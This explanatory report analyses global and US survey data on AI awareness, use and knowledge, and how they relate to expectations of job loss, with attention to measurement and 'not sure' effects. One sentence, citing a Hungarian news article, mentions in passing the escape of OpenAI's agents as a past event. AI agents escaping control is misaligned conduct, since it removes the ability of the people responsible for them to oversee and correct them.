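# AI awareness, national wealth and the fear of job loss: what public opinion surveys show

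## What the surveys measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that once required human intelligence, such as translating a contract, answering a customer or writing a program. Much paid work consists of tasks like these, so pollsters who ask about AI often ask about jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, Silver, Wike and Fagan, September 2026) presents the results of a 37-country survey from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in the United States. People in richer countries were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Many people in middle-income countries said they were not sure.

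Do people who know more about AI expect more job loss, or less? Why are Australians more likely than Nigerians to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs?

Comparing well-informed Australians with less informed ones gives a within-country correlation between AI awareness and fear of job loss. Comparing national averages, such as Australia's and Nigeria's, gives a between-country correlation, which doesn't show that people who know more about AI fear it more. The two correlations can have opposite signs. Australians could hear more about AI than Nigerians and also expect more job loss, even if the people who hear most in each country are the least pessimistic.

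"Knows more" is also vague, and pollsters have measured several different things under that description.

### Awareness, use, knowledge and exposure

Awareness is how much a person says they have heard or read about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew's earlier survey of 25 countries, offered three answers: "a lot", "a little" and "nothing at all". Nobody checks the answer, so one person may count a single long newspaper article as "a lot", while another who follows the subject weekly may choose "a little".

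Use means whether and how often a person uses AI tools, at work or elsewhere. Pew found in 2026 that 49% of US adults had used an AI chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). Such figures group someone who tried a chatbot once with a programmer who works with one all day, while questions about frequency distinguish between them.

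AI knowledge is what a person understands about AI. Researchers measure it with a test or by asking people to rate themselves, and the two are not interchangeable, since confident people can be wrong. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) tested whether US adults could identify six everyday uses of AI, including customer service chatbots and product recommendations based on earlier purchases. Three in ten got all six right. The test measures whether people recognise where companies use AI, so a respondent could pass it without knowing how the technology works or which tasks it does well, which seems more useful for forecasting jobs.

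The title of that study contains the word "awareness", and Pew Research Center's summary used "higher awareness" of AI to describe adults who scored better on the test. Two years later, Pew used the same word for adults who said they had heard or read a lot about AI.

Occupational exposure is the degree to which AI could do or change a job's tasks, whatever the worker believes. Researchers usually calculate it from descriptions of occupations, without surveying workers.

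Occupational exposure to AI, use, awareness and knowledge don't always go together. A translator who has never tried a chatbot has high exposure, because current AI translates text well. Her awareness may be high or low, depending on how much she has read about machine translation. A student who talks to a chatbot every day but has no job has high use and no occupational exposure. A retired engineer who reads technology news has high awareness and perhaps high knowledge, but low exposure and use.

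If the translator is more pessimistic than the student, the reason may be that her work is under threat, that he has seen how often chatbots make mistakes, or that he is younger. A survey that measures only one of the four cannot distinguish between these explanations. People with exposed jobs are often also the people who use AI, so it is easy to confuse the effect of exposure with the effect of use.

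### Four things people can say about jobs

The answers on the other side of the correlation need the same care.

Questions about expected job loss measure what people think will happen in a country. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans to think about "the U.S. over the next 20 years" and say whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference, with "not sure" as another option. A person can expect fewer jobs without being worried about it, and may even be glad.

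Worry about job loss is a feeling about the same prospect. Respondents say how worried they are that AI or machines will take over jobs in general. Someone who thinks mass job loss is unlikely but would be ruinous may worry more than someone who thinks it is certain but expects a generous state to cushion it.

Personal job worry concerns the respondent's own work. In one questionnaire for employees, people rate how far they agree that they are "personally worried about my future in my organisation" because technology is replacing staff. The question does not apply to retired people. A nurse may expect many jobs to disappear but still feel safe in her own.

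Pollsters measure general concern about AI without mentioning jobs. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. A respondent who is mainly concerned may be thinking of privacy, fake videos or their children's homework.

Pew asked Americans about both jobs and general concern about AI in the same survey on June 22–28, 2026. Of US adults, 71% expected fewer jobs and 52% were more concerned than excited. At least 19% therefore expected fewer jobs without being more concerned than excited, and the true share is probably higher, since some of the concerned did not expect fewer jobs. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose seven points, from 64%, while the share more concerned than excited rose one point. Using general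 concern as a proxy for fear of job loss would have missed most of the increase in the share expecting fewer jobs.

The outcome a survey measures can also shape its headline. Five days after Pew's report on job loss, the polling company Gallup published another 37-country survey. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighs concern. The two headlines are compatible, since a person can expect AI to cut jobs and still be hopeful about it overall, for example because of what it might do for medicine.

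### "Awareness" in management research

Management journals often use "AI awareness" differently from how a pollster would. Their usage goes back to Brougham and Haar (2017), who introduced a scale of "STARA awareness" (smart technology, artificial intelligence, robotics and algorithms). They defined it as the extent to which employees "feel their job could be replaced" by such technology.

Their respondents were 120 service-sector employees in New Zealand. The questionnaire opened with the information that STARA technologies "are expected to change some workplaces and jobs within the next 10 years". Employees then thought about their current job and rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

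- "I think my job could be replaced by STARA."
- The employee is personally worried that STARA will be able to replace what they now do in their job.
- The employee is personally worried about their future in their organisation because STARA is replacing employees.
- The employee is personally worried about their future in their industry, for the same reason.

None of the four statements is about what the employee has heard, read or understood. A robotics engineer who is sure her job is safe would strongly disagree with all four and get the lowest possible score for awareness, while a shop assistant who had never thought about robots but found the opening sentence alarming could get the highest.

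The scale measures personal job worry, with one statement of belief added. Brougham and Haar's factor analysis supports this description. Factor analysis identifies a shared pattern in the answers and gives each statement a loading, which is higher the more closely the statement fits that pattern. The three worry statements had loadings between 0.88 and 0.92, and the statement of belief had a loading of 0.70.

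So when a study reports that employees with more "AI awareness" are more afraid of losing their jobs to AI, part of the result comes from asking about the same worry twice. The "AI awareness" questions also overlap with job insecurity more generally, because Brougham and Haar adapted their statements from a job-insecurity questionnaire that includes the item "Are you personally worried about your job security?"

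The overlap in wording does not guarantee a strong correlation, though. In the New Zealand sample, the correlation between STARA awareness and general job insecurity was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was not statistically significant. With 120 people, the plausible range runs from about −0.07 to 0.28. Most respondents also disagreed with the statements (the average score was 1.7), which left little variation to correlate with job insecurity. People can evidently feel insecure about their jobs for reasons unrelated to technology. The overlap becomes a bigger problem the more directly the insecurity questions mention technology, and it is almost complete when they ask about AI taking the respondent's job.

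Later researchers have treated what the scale measures as a cause of insecurity. *The contingent effect of job automating technology awareness on perceived job insecurity*, for example, examines the effect of STARA awareness among employees in industries likely to automate heavily. Such work cannot show that learning about AI makes workers insecure, because the scale does not measure learning, as the everyday sense of "awareness" might suggest.

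### Income classes, GDP and medians

To compare richer and poorer countries, Pew uses the World Bank's four income classes: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. The Bank sorts countries by gross national income per person, which is everything a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad, divided by the population. Pew merges the two middle classes and compares them with the high-income countries. Its 2026 survey includes no low-income countries, so the comparison leaves out the poorest countries in the world. The middle-income category is also broad and includes both Kenya and Mexico.

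The other common measure is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. Poushter and colleagues put it at about $86,000 in the United States and $2,200 in Kenya. GDP per person is usually close to national income per person. Because it gives each country a number rather than a category, analysts can use it to check whether opinion shifts gradually as countries get richer.

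Both measure a country's yearly income, although people loosely call high-income countries "wealthy". Neither measures the income of individual respondents. A software developer in Lagos may earn more than a cleaner in Sydney, but Pew still groups the developer with people in middle-income countries and the cleaner with people in high-income ones.

Pew summarises the results from many countries by reporting the median, which is the middle value when the national percentages are ranked from highest to lowest. In 2025, the median share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34% across 25 countries. This was the figure for the Netherlands, which ranked thirteenth. Pew can also calculate a median for each income class.

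Each country counts equally in a median, so India has no more weight than the Netherlands, and a median of 34% does not mean that 34% of all the people in those countries hold the view. In 2025, the medians for having heard a lot, a little and nothing at all about AI were 34%, 47% and 14%, which add up to 95%. Some people gave no answer, but the medians might not add up to 100% even if everyone had answered, because each can come from a different country.

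### Pew's 2026 survey

Pew runs a Global Attitudes Survey every spring. Pew Research Center's June report *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally as Fewer Say U.S. Is a Reliable Partner* includes the methodology for the 2026 round and lists 36 countries and territories besides the United States. The total of 37 matches the number in the AI report, so the AI answers very probably come from the same round. The Wire's *The World Has Lost Faith in Trump India Remains Uncertain* reports that the survey ran from February 8 to May 13, 2026, with about 42,000 respondents.

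Gallup, Langer Research Associates and Social Research Centre directed the survey's fieldwork. They used national samples meant to represent each country's whole adult population, whereas some online polls on the same subject cover only internet users. Interviewers reached people by telephone or in person, and some respondents answered online.

In the United States, Pew surveys its own panel, which it recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. In the wave of March 23–29, 2026, 3,507 of the 4,046 panellists invited took part, nearly all of them online, for a response rate of 87%. The rate falls to 3% when Pew also counts people who were invited to join the panel but didn't, and those who have since left it. Weighting corrects for known imbalances in traits such as age and education, but not for every way in which people willing to respond differ from the rest.

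American answers on AI may also be more recent than those from other countries. In 2025, Pew took its US figures on awareness and concern from a separate survey in June, after fieldwork elsewhere had ended. In June 2026, it again asked Americans about jobs and concern.

The jobs question has the form already described, presumably with each country's name in place of "the U.S." It sets a horizon of 20 years, so a respondent who expects a bad decade followed by a full recovery could reasonably choose "will not make much difference". It also leaves out scale, so someone who expects 1% of jobs to disappear and someone who expects half to disappear would both answer "fewer jobs".

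The "not sure" option matters most when comparing countries. Without it, people with no view would have to guess or skip the question. Pew can report how many people are unsure, but it still includes them when calculating the percentage who expect fewer jobs. If three quarters of people with an opinion expect fewer jobs in each of two countries, but 10% of people are unsure in one and 40% in the other, the published figures will be about 68% and 45%. The 23-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many people are unsure.

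Pew's interview methods may also affect the not-sure share. In 2025 it telephoned people in 13 countries, all high-income. It interviewed people face to face in ten, including Nigeria, and all of these were middle-income except Israel. Australians answered through a panel that was mainly online. People may find it easier to tick "not sure" on a screen than to admit it to an interviewer in person, or a patient interviewer may make them more willing to admit it. If Pew used the same methods in the same countries in 2026, any such effect would look like a difference between rich and poor countries.

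## People who have heard more about AI

In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the share of adults who had heard or read "a lot" about AI ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan, with a median of 34%. It was 52% in France, 51% in Germany and 14% in India. People in richer countries had mostly heard more. Poushter and colleagues put the correlation between awareness and GDP per person at 0.81, which means that about two thirds (0.81 squared) of the variation in awareness between countries is associated with variation in GDP per person.

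South Korea is a rich country with a large electronics industry, yet only 21% of its adults said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 30% in South Africa. The share was 52% among South Koreans under 35 but only 6% among those aged 50 and over.

Elsewhere many people had heard nothing about AI, including 49% of Kenyans and 43% of Indonesians. In India 35% had heard nothing and about a fifth did not answer. Someone who has never heard of AI is unlikely to have a view on what it will do to jobs over 20 years, so surveys in countries like these should produce many "not sure" answers.

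### Age, education and gender

Young adults had heard more than older ones in every country except South Africa, where Pew found no statistically significant difference.

| % who have heard "a lot" about AI, 2025 | All adults | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53 | 77 | 65 | 39 |
| Germany | 51 | 72 | 55 | 41 |
| United States | 47 | 60 | 49 | 38 |
| Greece | 34 | 68 | 38 | 20 |
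| South Korea | 21 | 52 | 23 | 6 |
| Mexico | 19 | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| India | 14 | 19 | 11 | 9 |
| Kenya | 12 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

In both Japan and Kenya, people under 35 are about twice as likely as people over 50 to have heard a lot about AI, but the gap is 38 percentage points in Japan and seven in Kenya. Age cannot explain why Kenyans have heard less than the Japanese. Kenya's population is much younger, which should raise its figure, and even Japanese people over 50 have heard more than Kenyans under 35.

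People with more education have also heard more about AI, though Pew defines "more education" differently across countries. In middle-income countries the better-educated group starts at upper secondary school, and in high-income countries it starts above that, so someone whose education ended with secondary school counts as better educated in Kenya but not in Germany. In the United States, 60% of adults with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about AI, against 38% of those with a high school diploma or less, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. In the same two groups, 46% and 20% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day. Comparing people by awareness therefore partly means comparing them by education and use.

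In every country surveyed, people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. In Poland, 68% of them had, compared with 26% of everyone else.

Men claimed more awareness of AI than women in about half of the countries, including Hungary (49% to 27%) and the United States (53% to 41%). Some of this may be bluffing. *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of men claimed to know about an AI figure who does not exist. If women make such claims less often, part of the gender gap reflects men's greater willingness to claim awareness. Bluffing could also distort the link between awareness and views on jobs, since men who bluff about what they know are probably also reluctant to answer "not sure".

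Awareness kept growing in 2026, as Lippert reported, and so did concern in some countries. The interviews ended in mid-May. Horváth (2026) points out in the Hungarian news article *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* that people therefore answered before they could have known about the escape of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

### What they expect for jobs

People with high awareness of AI are more concerned about its impact on jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), an account of Pew's 37-country survey. TechSpot doesn't give the number of countries where this is true or the size of the gap, so readers can't tell how widespread or strong the pattern is. Its wording is also loose, since it describes what people are concerned about, while Pew asked what they expect.

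TechSpot also reports that in many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely than others to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Better-educated people have generally heard more about AI, so this is some indirect support for a link between awareness and pessimism about jobs. But the pattern could also have nothing to do with awareness if people with office jobs were simply thinking about their own line of work.

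The link between hearing more about AI and expecting job losses is less clear when Americans are compared by age. In 2025, 62% of Americans under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Yet Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that in 2024, 61% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 69% of those aged 50 to 64. If awareness were the main influence on expectations, the youngest adults should have been the most pessimistic. By 2026 the two groups were about level, at 73% and 72%. The oldest Americans were the least likely to expect fewer jobs in both years, which is consistent with their lower awareness of AI.

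### Less concerned about AI in daily life

General concern seems to follow the opposite pattern. In 18 of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, and in many countries women were more likely to be mainly concerned than men. Poushter and colleagues also found more concern among people with less education, and more excitement among people who are online almost constantly. In each comparison, the group that has heard more about AI is less concerned or more excited.

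These comparisons are between groups, so they make it likely but not certain that the individuals who have heard most about AI are less concerned. Young people could be mostly relaxed about AI even if the few of them who follow it closely are the most alarmed. The age pattern also no longer holds in the United States. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over. By 2026, the figure for under-30s had risen to 55%, higher than the 47% for people aged 50 to 64.

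National averages do not show the same pattern. Across the 25 countries, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI has a weak positive correlation with the share who were mainly concerned (about 0.36, calculated from Pew's published percentages). With only 25 countries, this could easily be chance. In Japan and Germany, awareness was high and concern was fairly low, with 28% and 29% mainly concerned. In Brazil, 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned.

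People who have heard more about AI can be more pessimistic about jobs but less concerned overall, because the question about daily life covers much more than work. For example, an accountant in Warsaw who reads about AI every week might think software will do most bookkeeping by the 2040s, so she answers "fewer jobs". But she is glad that AI already drafts her emails, so she answers "equally concerned and excited" about AI in daily life. Her neighbour has barely heard of AI, dislikes the idea of it and doesn't know how it will affect employment. He answers "more concerned than excited" about daily life and "not sure" about jobs.

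In South Korea, 61% chose the "equally" answer in 2025 and only 16% were mainly concerned about AI, yet a year later 76% expected fewer jobs. Even if the share who were mainly concerned had risen by ten points in the meantime, at least half of South Korean adults would expect job losses without being mainly concerned about AI.

### The arithmetic of "not sure"

Another difference between the accountant and her neighbour is that she has a view about jobs and he does not. A difference in the share of people who answer "not sure" can make well-informed people look more pessimistic than less informed people, just as it can make one country look more pessimistic than another.

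Let u be the share of people who are not sure, and p the share expecting fewer jobs among those who do have a view. Leaving aside people who refuse to answer, the percentage that pollsters publish is

(1 − u) × p

because only 1 − u of the public has a view at all. Suppose that among people who have heard little about AI, u is 40% and p is 41.7%. The published figure is 0.6 × 41.7%, or 25%. Now suppose that among people who have heard a lot, u is only 10%, but those with a view divide in exactly the same way. The published figure is 0.9 × 41.7%, or 37.5%. The second group looks half as pessimistic again as the first, although people with a view think the same in both. Likewise, if u fell from 40% to 10% over time in one country, the figure would rise by 12.5 points without anybody who had a view changing it.

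The other answers can show whether this has happened. In the invented figures below, the first two columns of numbers show the two groups just described, and the third shows a group whose opinions really differ.

| % giving each answer | Heard little | Heard a lot, same opinions | Heard a lot, different opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Not much difference | 20 | 30 | 25 |
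| More jobs | 15 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Not sure | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| *Fewer jobs, among those with a view* | *41.7* | *41.7* | *55.6* |

When the two groups differ only in how many people are unsure, the shares expecting more jobs and fewer jobs rise by the same factor, here one and a half. When opinions differ too, the shares rise by different factors or move in opposite directions. Comparing the groups therefore requires both shares, since people who have heard a lot may be more likely to expect fewer jobs and also more likely to expect more. Subtracting one share from the other can mislead, because the difference between "fewer" and "more" grows from 10 points to 15 in the second group only because more people have a view. Dividing one share by the other works better, and so does leaving out the people who are not sure.

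TechSpot's remark about highly aware people covers only pessimism about jobs, so it is consistent with either description of the group that has heard a lot about AI. TechSpot also reports that much of the gap in middle-income countries reflects greater uncertainty among people with lower incomes and less education. Many of these people have also heard little about AI, so uncertainty probably accounts for a good part of the awareness gap in those countries too.

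The possible size of this effect depends on how many people are unsure. In Hungary, Horváth reports, 50% expected fewer jobs, 17% not much difference and 6% more jobs, while over a quarter were unsure. Among Hungarians with a view, 68% expected fewer jobs. If those who were unsure formed views in the same proportions, the published figure would rise by 18 points. In the United States, where 14% were unsure, it would rise by about 12 points, from 71% to 83%.

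This reasoning assumes that people who are unsure will divide like the rest once they hear more, which may not be true. If they were more or less hopeful than average, p would change as they formed views, even if nobody else changed their mind. So even the pattern in the last column would not prove that hearing about AI turns optimists into pessimists.

### The United States since 2022

Pew Research Center has asked Americans about AI for longer than it has asked people in most other countries. The awareness figures below come from its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

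| % of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read "a lot" about AI | 26 | 33 | 40 | 47 | 48 |
| More concerned than excited | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Expect fewer jobs | – | – | 64 | – | 71 |

Awareness rose by 22 points in four years. Only one of those points came in the last year, when Pew also dropped a short preamble from the question, so the last two figures are not quite comparable. What people mean by "AI" may also have changed. When Pew asked Americans in 2026 which technology they thought of first, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots grew from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, much faster than awareness of AI as a whole.

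Pew's figures give little support to the headline claim of Wilkins (2026), *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, which links Americans' growing familiarity with AI to a rise in negative feeling. Nearly all of the rise in general concern came between 2022 and 2023, when concern jumped by 14 points and awareness rose by seven. Over the next two years, awareness rose by another 14 points and concern fell slightly. If learning about AI made people dislike it, Americans should have become much more negative over those two years.

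There are only two readings on jobs, and the figure rose between them, as did awareness. Many other things also rose between 2024 and 2026. Two readings can only show a rise, a fall or no change, so the fact that both measures rose is very weak evidence of a link.

The uncertainty explanation can be checked here, and it accounts for only a minor part of the rise. Pew Research Center found that the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while the share saying AI "will not make much difference" fell from 14% to 10%. Among Americans with a view, the share expecting fewer jobs therefore rose from about 77% to 83%. If it had stayed at 77%, the 2026 figure for all Americans would have been about 66%. So roughly two of the seven points come from more people giving a view, and the other five from a change in views, mostly away from the idea that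 AI won't make much difference.

Greater awareness can explain only part of the seven-point rise in the share of Americans who expect fewer jobs. The share who had heard a lot about AI grew by eight points between 2024 and 2026. If these people were always 20 points more likely than other Americans to expect fewer jobs, that growth would add 0.08 × 20, or 1.6 points. A larger gap would add more, but the gap could not have exceeded 60 points in 2024, when 40% had heard a lot and 64% of all adults expected fewer jobs. A 60-point gap would mean that everyone who had heard a lot expected fewer jobs, along with 40% of everyone else. Even that unrealistic gap would add only 4.8 points, so some Americans must have become more pessimistic without moving from "a little" to "a lot".

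People who had already heard a lot about AI in 2024 may still have been influenced by what they heard afterward. The answer "a lot" has no upper limit, so they could have heard twice as much by 2026, or the same amount with more of it about layoffs. In the second case, the content of the news would matter more than the quantity, which is all that Pew's awareness question measures.

Awareness and pessimism could also rise together without awareness causing the pessimism. AI systems improved quickly over these years, which gave journalists more to write about and workers better reasons to expect job losses, whether or not they followed the news. People may also start reading about AI because they already fear for their jobs. For example, a translator whose agency has just cut its rates may look up what translation software can do.

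The share of Americans under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 13 points among those aged 65 and over. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points among the under-30s and by five among the oldest group. Hearing about AI could have made young adults more pessimistic about jobs, but bad news about hiring would produce the same pattern, because the under-30s are also the people looking for their first jobs and most of the over-65s have retired. Interviewing the same people year after year would show whether they heard about AI before they became pessimistic. Experiments can test whether the information causes the pessimism, because researchers choose at random who gets it.

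## People who use AI and people who understand it

People who use a chatbot at work learn which of their own tasks it does well, and this may frighten or reassure them. If use had a strong effect either way, the share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs should differ between users and non-users.

Pew Research Center's June 2026 report on Americans and AI, which presents a February survey of 5,119 adults, has no question about job loss. It breaks down views of AI's wider effects by age, income and other traits, but not by chatbot use. Pew asked Americans about both chatbots and jobs in a single survey in August 2024, so anyone with the individual answers could compare the views of chatbot users and non-users on jobs.

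The 2026 breakdowns still help, because some of these groups use chatbots much more than others.

| % of US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be good for society | Expect AI to be bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66 | 14 | 48 |
| Ages 30–49 | 61 | 17 | 39 |
| Ages 50–64 | 42 | 18 | 38 |
| Ages 65 and over | 23 | 15 | 35 |
| Lower income | 41 | 14 | 40 |
| Middle income | 49 | 16 | 42 |
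| Upper income | 66 | 23 | 33 |
| Men | 50 | 22 | 36 |
| Women | 47 | 11 | 43 |

Comparisons by age suggest that chatbot users are more negative about AI, while comparisons by income suggest they are more positive. Adults under 30 and adults with upper incomes use chatbots at the same rate, yet the younger group is 15 points more likely to think AI will be bad for society. Women are about as likely as men to use chatbots, though less likely to use them daily, and are half as likely to expect AI to be good for society. Something other than chatbot use must account for most of these differences in opinion.

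Pew found that people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than those who had heard a little to think it would be good for them personally (29% against 17%), but equally likely to think it would be bad (31% in both groups). Those who had heard a little were more likely to be unsure.

Among chatbot users, 61% told Pew that chatbots help their productivity and 9% said they hurt it. Productivity gains don't necessarily reassure people about their jobs, since an employee who finishes the day's work by lunchtime may wonder how long the company will keep two people in the same role.

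### What Claude users say about their jobs

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) covers 80,508 users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, who answered open questions about their hopes and fears in December 2025. One fifth voiced concern about AI displacing workers. A market researcher, for example, said AI had clearly made them more capable but might replace their work in future.

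Nobody asked these users directly whether they feared for their jobs. Anthropic had Claude classify their answers, so someone who was worried about work but wrote about privacy instead would not count as worried about work.

Claude also rated how much AI had changed the speed of people's work, from 1 (much slower) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much faster), and identified those who said that AI was already replacing their own role or soon would. People whom AI had slowed down were relatively likely to see a threat to their job. Among everyone else, the share who saw one rose steadily as the speedup increased.

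The people AI slowed down included artists and writers who found it too rigid for their own work but expected it to make work in their field harder to find. Among those with large speedups, one accountant had built a tool that cut a two-hour task to 15 minutes. Such an experience could itself cause alarm, but the pattern may partly reflect people's occupations. Programmers, for instance, tend to get large speedups and also have jobs with many tasks that AI can do. Workers early in their careers were also much more worried than senior ones, which may be one reason young Americans can be both keen users and pessimists.

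In a follow-up survey, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users directly about jobs and linked about 9,700 users' answers to records of how they used Claude. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within 12 months. Of those, 38% (about 4% of all respondents) gave AI as a reason.

Some users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, such as translating a document, while others work through a problem with it step by step. The people who handed over the most were more optimistic than others about how AI would affect their pay, their job security and their chances of finding new work. They also expected AI to be able to do more of their tasks within a year, so their optimism didn't come from thinking AI was weak.

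This may not contradict the earlier finding that people with the largest speedups worry more, because the two surveys measured different things. Handing over a task doesn't always save much time, and a programmer may think AI threatens her role but still expect it to raise her pay if she keeps the job. The follow-up sample was also unusual, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics and only 12% were women.

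Neither survey has a comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so the surveys can show which Claude users worry most, but not whether Claude users worry more than other people. An illustrator who refuses to use chatbots because she blames AI for her lost commissions would be in neither sample.

The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes a separate Anthropic survey, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 members of the American public in November and December 2025. The "over half" in that headline and the fifth of Claude users who voiced concern measure different things, because the Claude users counted as concerned only if they happened to bring up the subject. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that using AI calms people.

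### Does use change attitudes, or do attitudes lead to use?

Even a good survey of users and non-users would not show whether using AI causes any difference in their attitudes. Using AI may calm people, because they see it make mistakes or find that it takes over the dull parts of their work. It may also alarm them, if it does in seconds what they trained for years to do. Attitudes also affect who chooses to use AI.

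AI users can be less fearful of job loss than non-users even if using AI changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 500 people in a town of 1,000 fear AI will take jobs and 500 do not. If 30% of the fearful people and 60% of the others start using a chatbot, the town will have 450 users, of whom 150 (33%) are fearful, and 550 non-users, of whom 350 (64%) are fearful. Fear could also lead people to use AI. An office clerk who expects to be replaced might learn to use it to stay employable, and if many people did that, users would look more fearful.

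Some people avoid AI because of their attitudes toward it. When Pew Research Center asked Americans who don't use chatbots about their major reasons, 60% said lack of interest, 54% said worries about their personal information, and 45% said distrust of chatbots' accuracy. None of the five possible reasons Pew offered was about jobs, so it is unclear how many people avoid AI because they fear for their work.

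Anthropic tried to address this problem by accounting for how long each person had used Claude, on the theory that enthusiasts sign up early. The link between handing over tasks and optimism barely changed. That is mildly reassuring, but some enthusiasts started using Claude only recently, and some early users signed up only because a colleague insisted. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule out that enthusiasm comes first.

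Panel data, collected from the same people before and after they start using AI, would be better. Some members of Pew's panel probably answered in both August 2024 and 2026, but Pew's June 2026 report tracks trends by comparing national totals, not individuals' answers. Anthropic plans to repeat its follow-up survey every month, but its first results compare different users at roughly the same time.

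Chatbot use among American adults rose by 16 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven. If using AI makes people less pessimistic about jobs, something else more than offset that effect.

### Testing what people know

In the survey behind *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who often used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) found a range of possible uses of AI more acceptable, but people with a better understanding of AI ethics found them less acceptable.

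Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less were usually keener to use it. When the researchers asked 301 people online to guess, 64% said the opposite, that people with more knowledge would want to use AI more.

Their main test has 25 multiple-choice questions on where companies use AI, how it works, how to use it well and what the law requires. The researchers chose the questions from a list of 47, with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. For a second test, they had Claude and ChatGPT write a question on each of 17 skills that earlier researchers had identified as the core of AI literacy.

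Four of their seven studies give a simple correlation between test scores and willingness to use AI. The correlations below are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Participants | Willingness to use AI, as measured | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Would let a chatbot help with or write their assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Had used five kinds of AI tools in the past six months | −0.28 |
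| 1,006 US adults, representative sample | Preferred AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Were interested in AI products and services in general | −0.07 |

These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that test scores account for about 10% of the variation in willingness among the representative sample and only 0.5% among the 1,000 online participants, who answered the most general question. Among the students, willingness fell by 0.05 points with each extra correct answer, on a five-point scale from not using the chatbot at all to handing in its work unedited. A student with 20 correct answers would be about a quarter of a point less willing than one with 15.

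Tully and colleagues think AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Suppose a program predicts how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows little about AI may feel that the program must have a sense of humour, and so be awed by it and want to try it. Someone who knows that it matches patterns in earlier jokes and ratings will be less impressed. In two of the studies, people who scored low on AI knowledge were more likely to see AI as magical, and this statistically accounted for at least some of their greater willingness to use it.

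If the explanation is right, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. The researchers tested this by giving 1,006 people one of two sets of tasks. Low scorers were more willing to rely on AI for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but the pattern reversed for the other tasks. Knowing more about AI evidently doesn't make people less willing to rely on it in general. But the researchers didn't teach anyone about AI, so the low and high scorers may also have differed in other ways that affected their willingness.

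None of the main outcomes in these studies is about jobs, and people who like using AI may still expect it to reduce employment. The closest question asked the 1,000 online participants about AI's impact on humanity. People with lower scores were slightly more afraid (a correlation of about −0.11) and thought AI less capable, yet they were keener to use it. The research is therefore weak support for the idea that knowledge makes people fear AI, and on this one question the correlation runs the other way.

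Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries. They measured willingness with an online survey by the polling company Ipsos, taking the average share of adults who agreed with four statements about AI products, such as that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This share was about six percentage points lower in countries with twice the AI knowledge. Adjusting for the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, reduced the difference to under four points.

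This comparison measures "knowledge" with an index of AI talent, which includes the number of people with AI job titles, online programming activity and AI coursework. The index reflects the strength of a country's AI workforce, and a country can have many AI engineers while most of its citizens know little about AI. The Ipsos survey also dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

### A closer look at one of the studies

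The study of 401 online workers is useful because it asked people what they had done rather than what they might do. It covered image generators, productivity tools, website design services, health apps and writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and the researchers averaged the five answers. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data and separated writing assistants from the other four.

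He confirmed the overall result, but most of it came from the less popular tools. According to his model, the chance that a person had never used one of these tools rises from 50% for someone with a very low test score (two standard deviations below average) to 82% for someone with a very high one (two above). For writing assistants, it rises only from 27% to 35%, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

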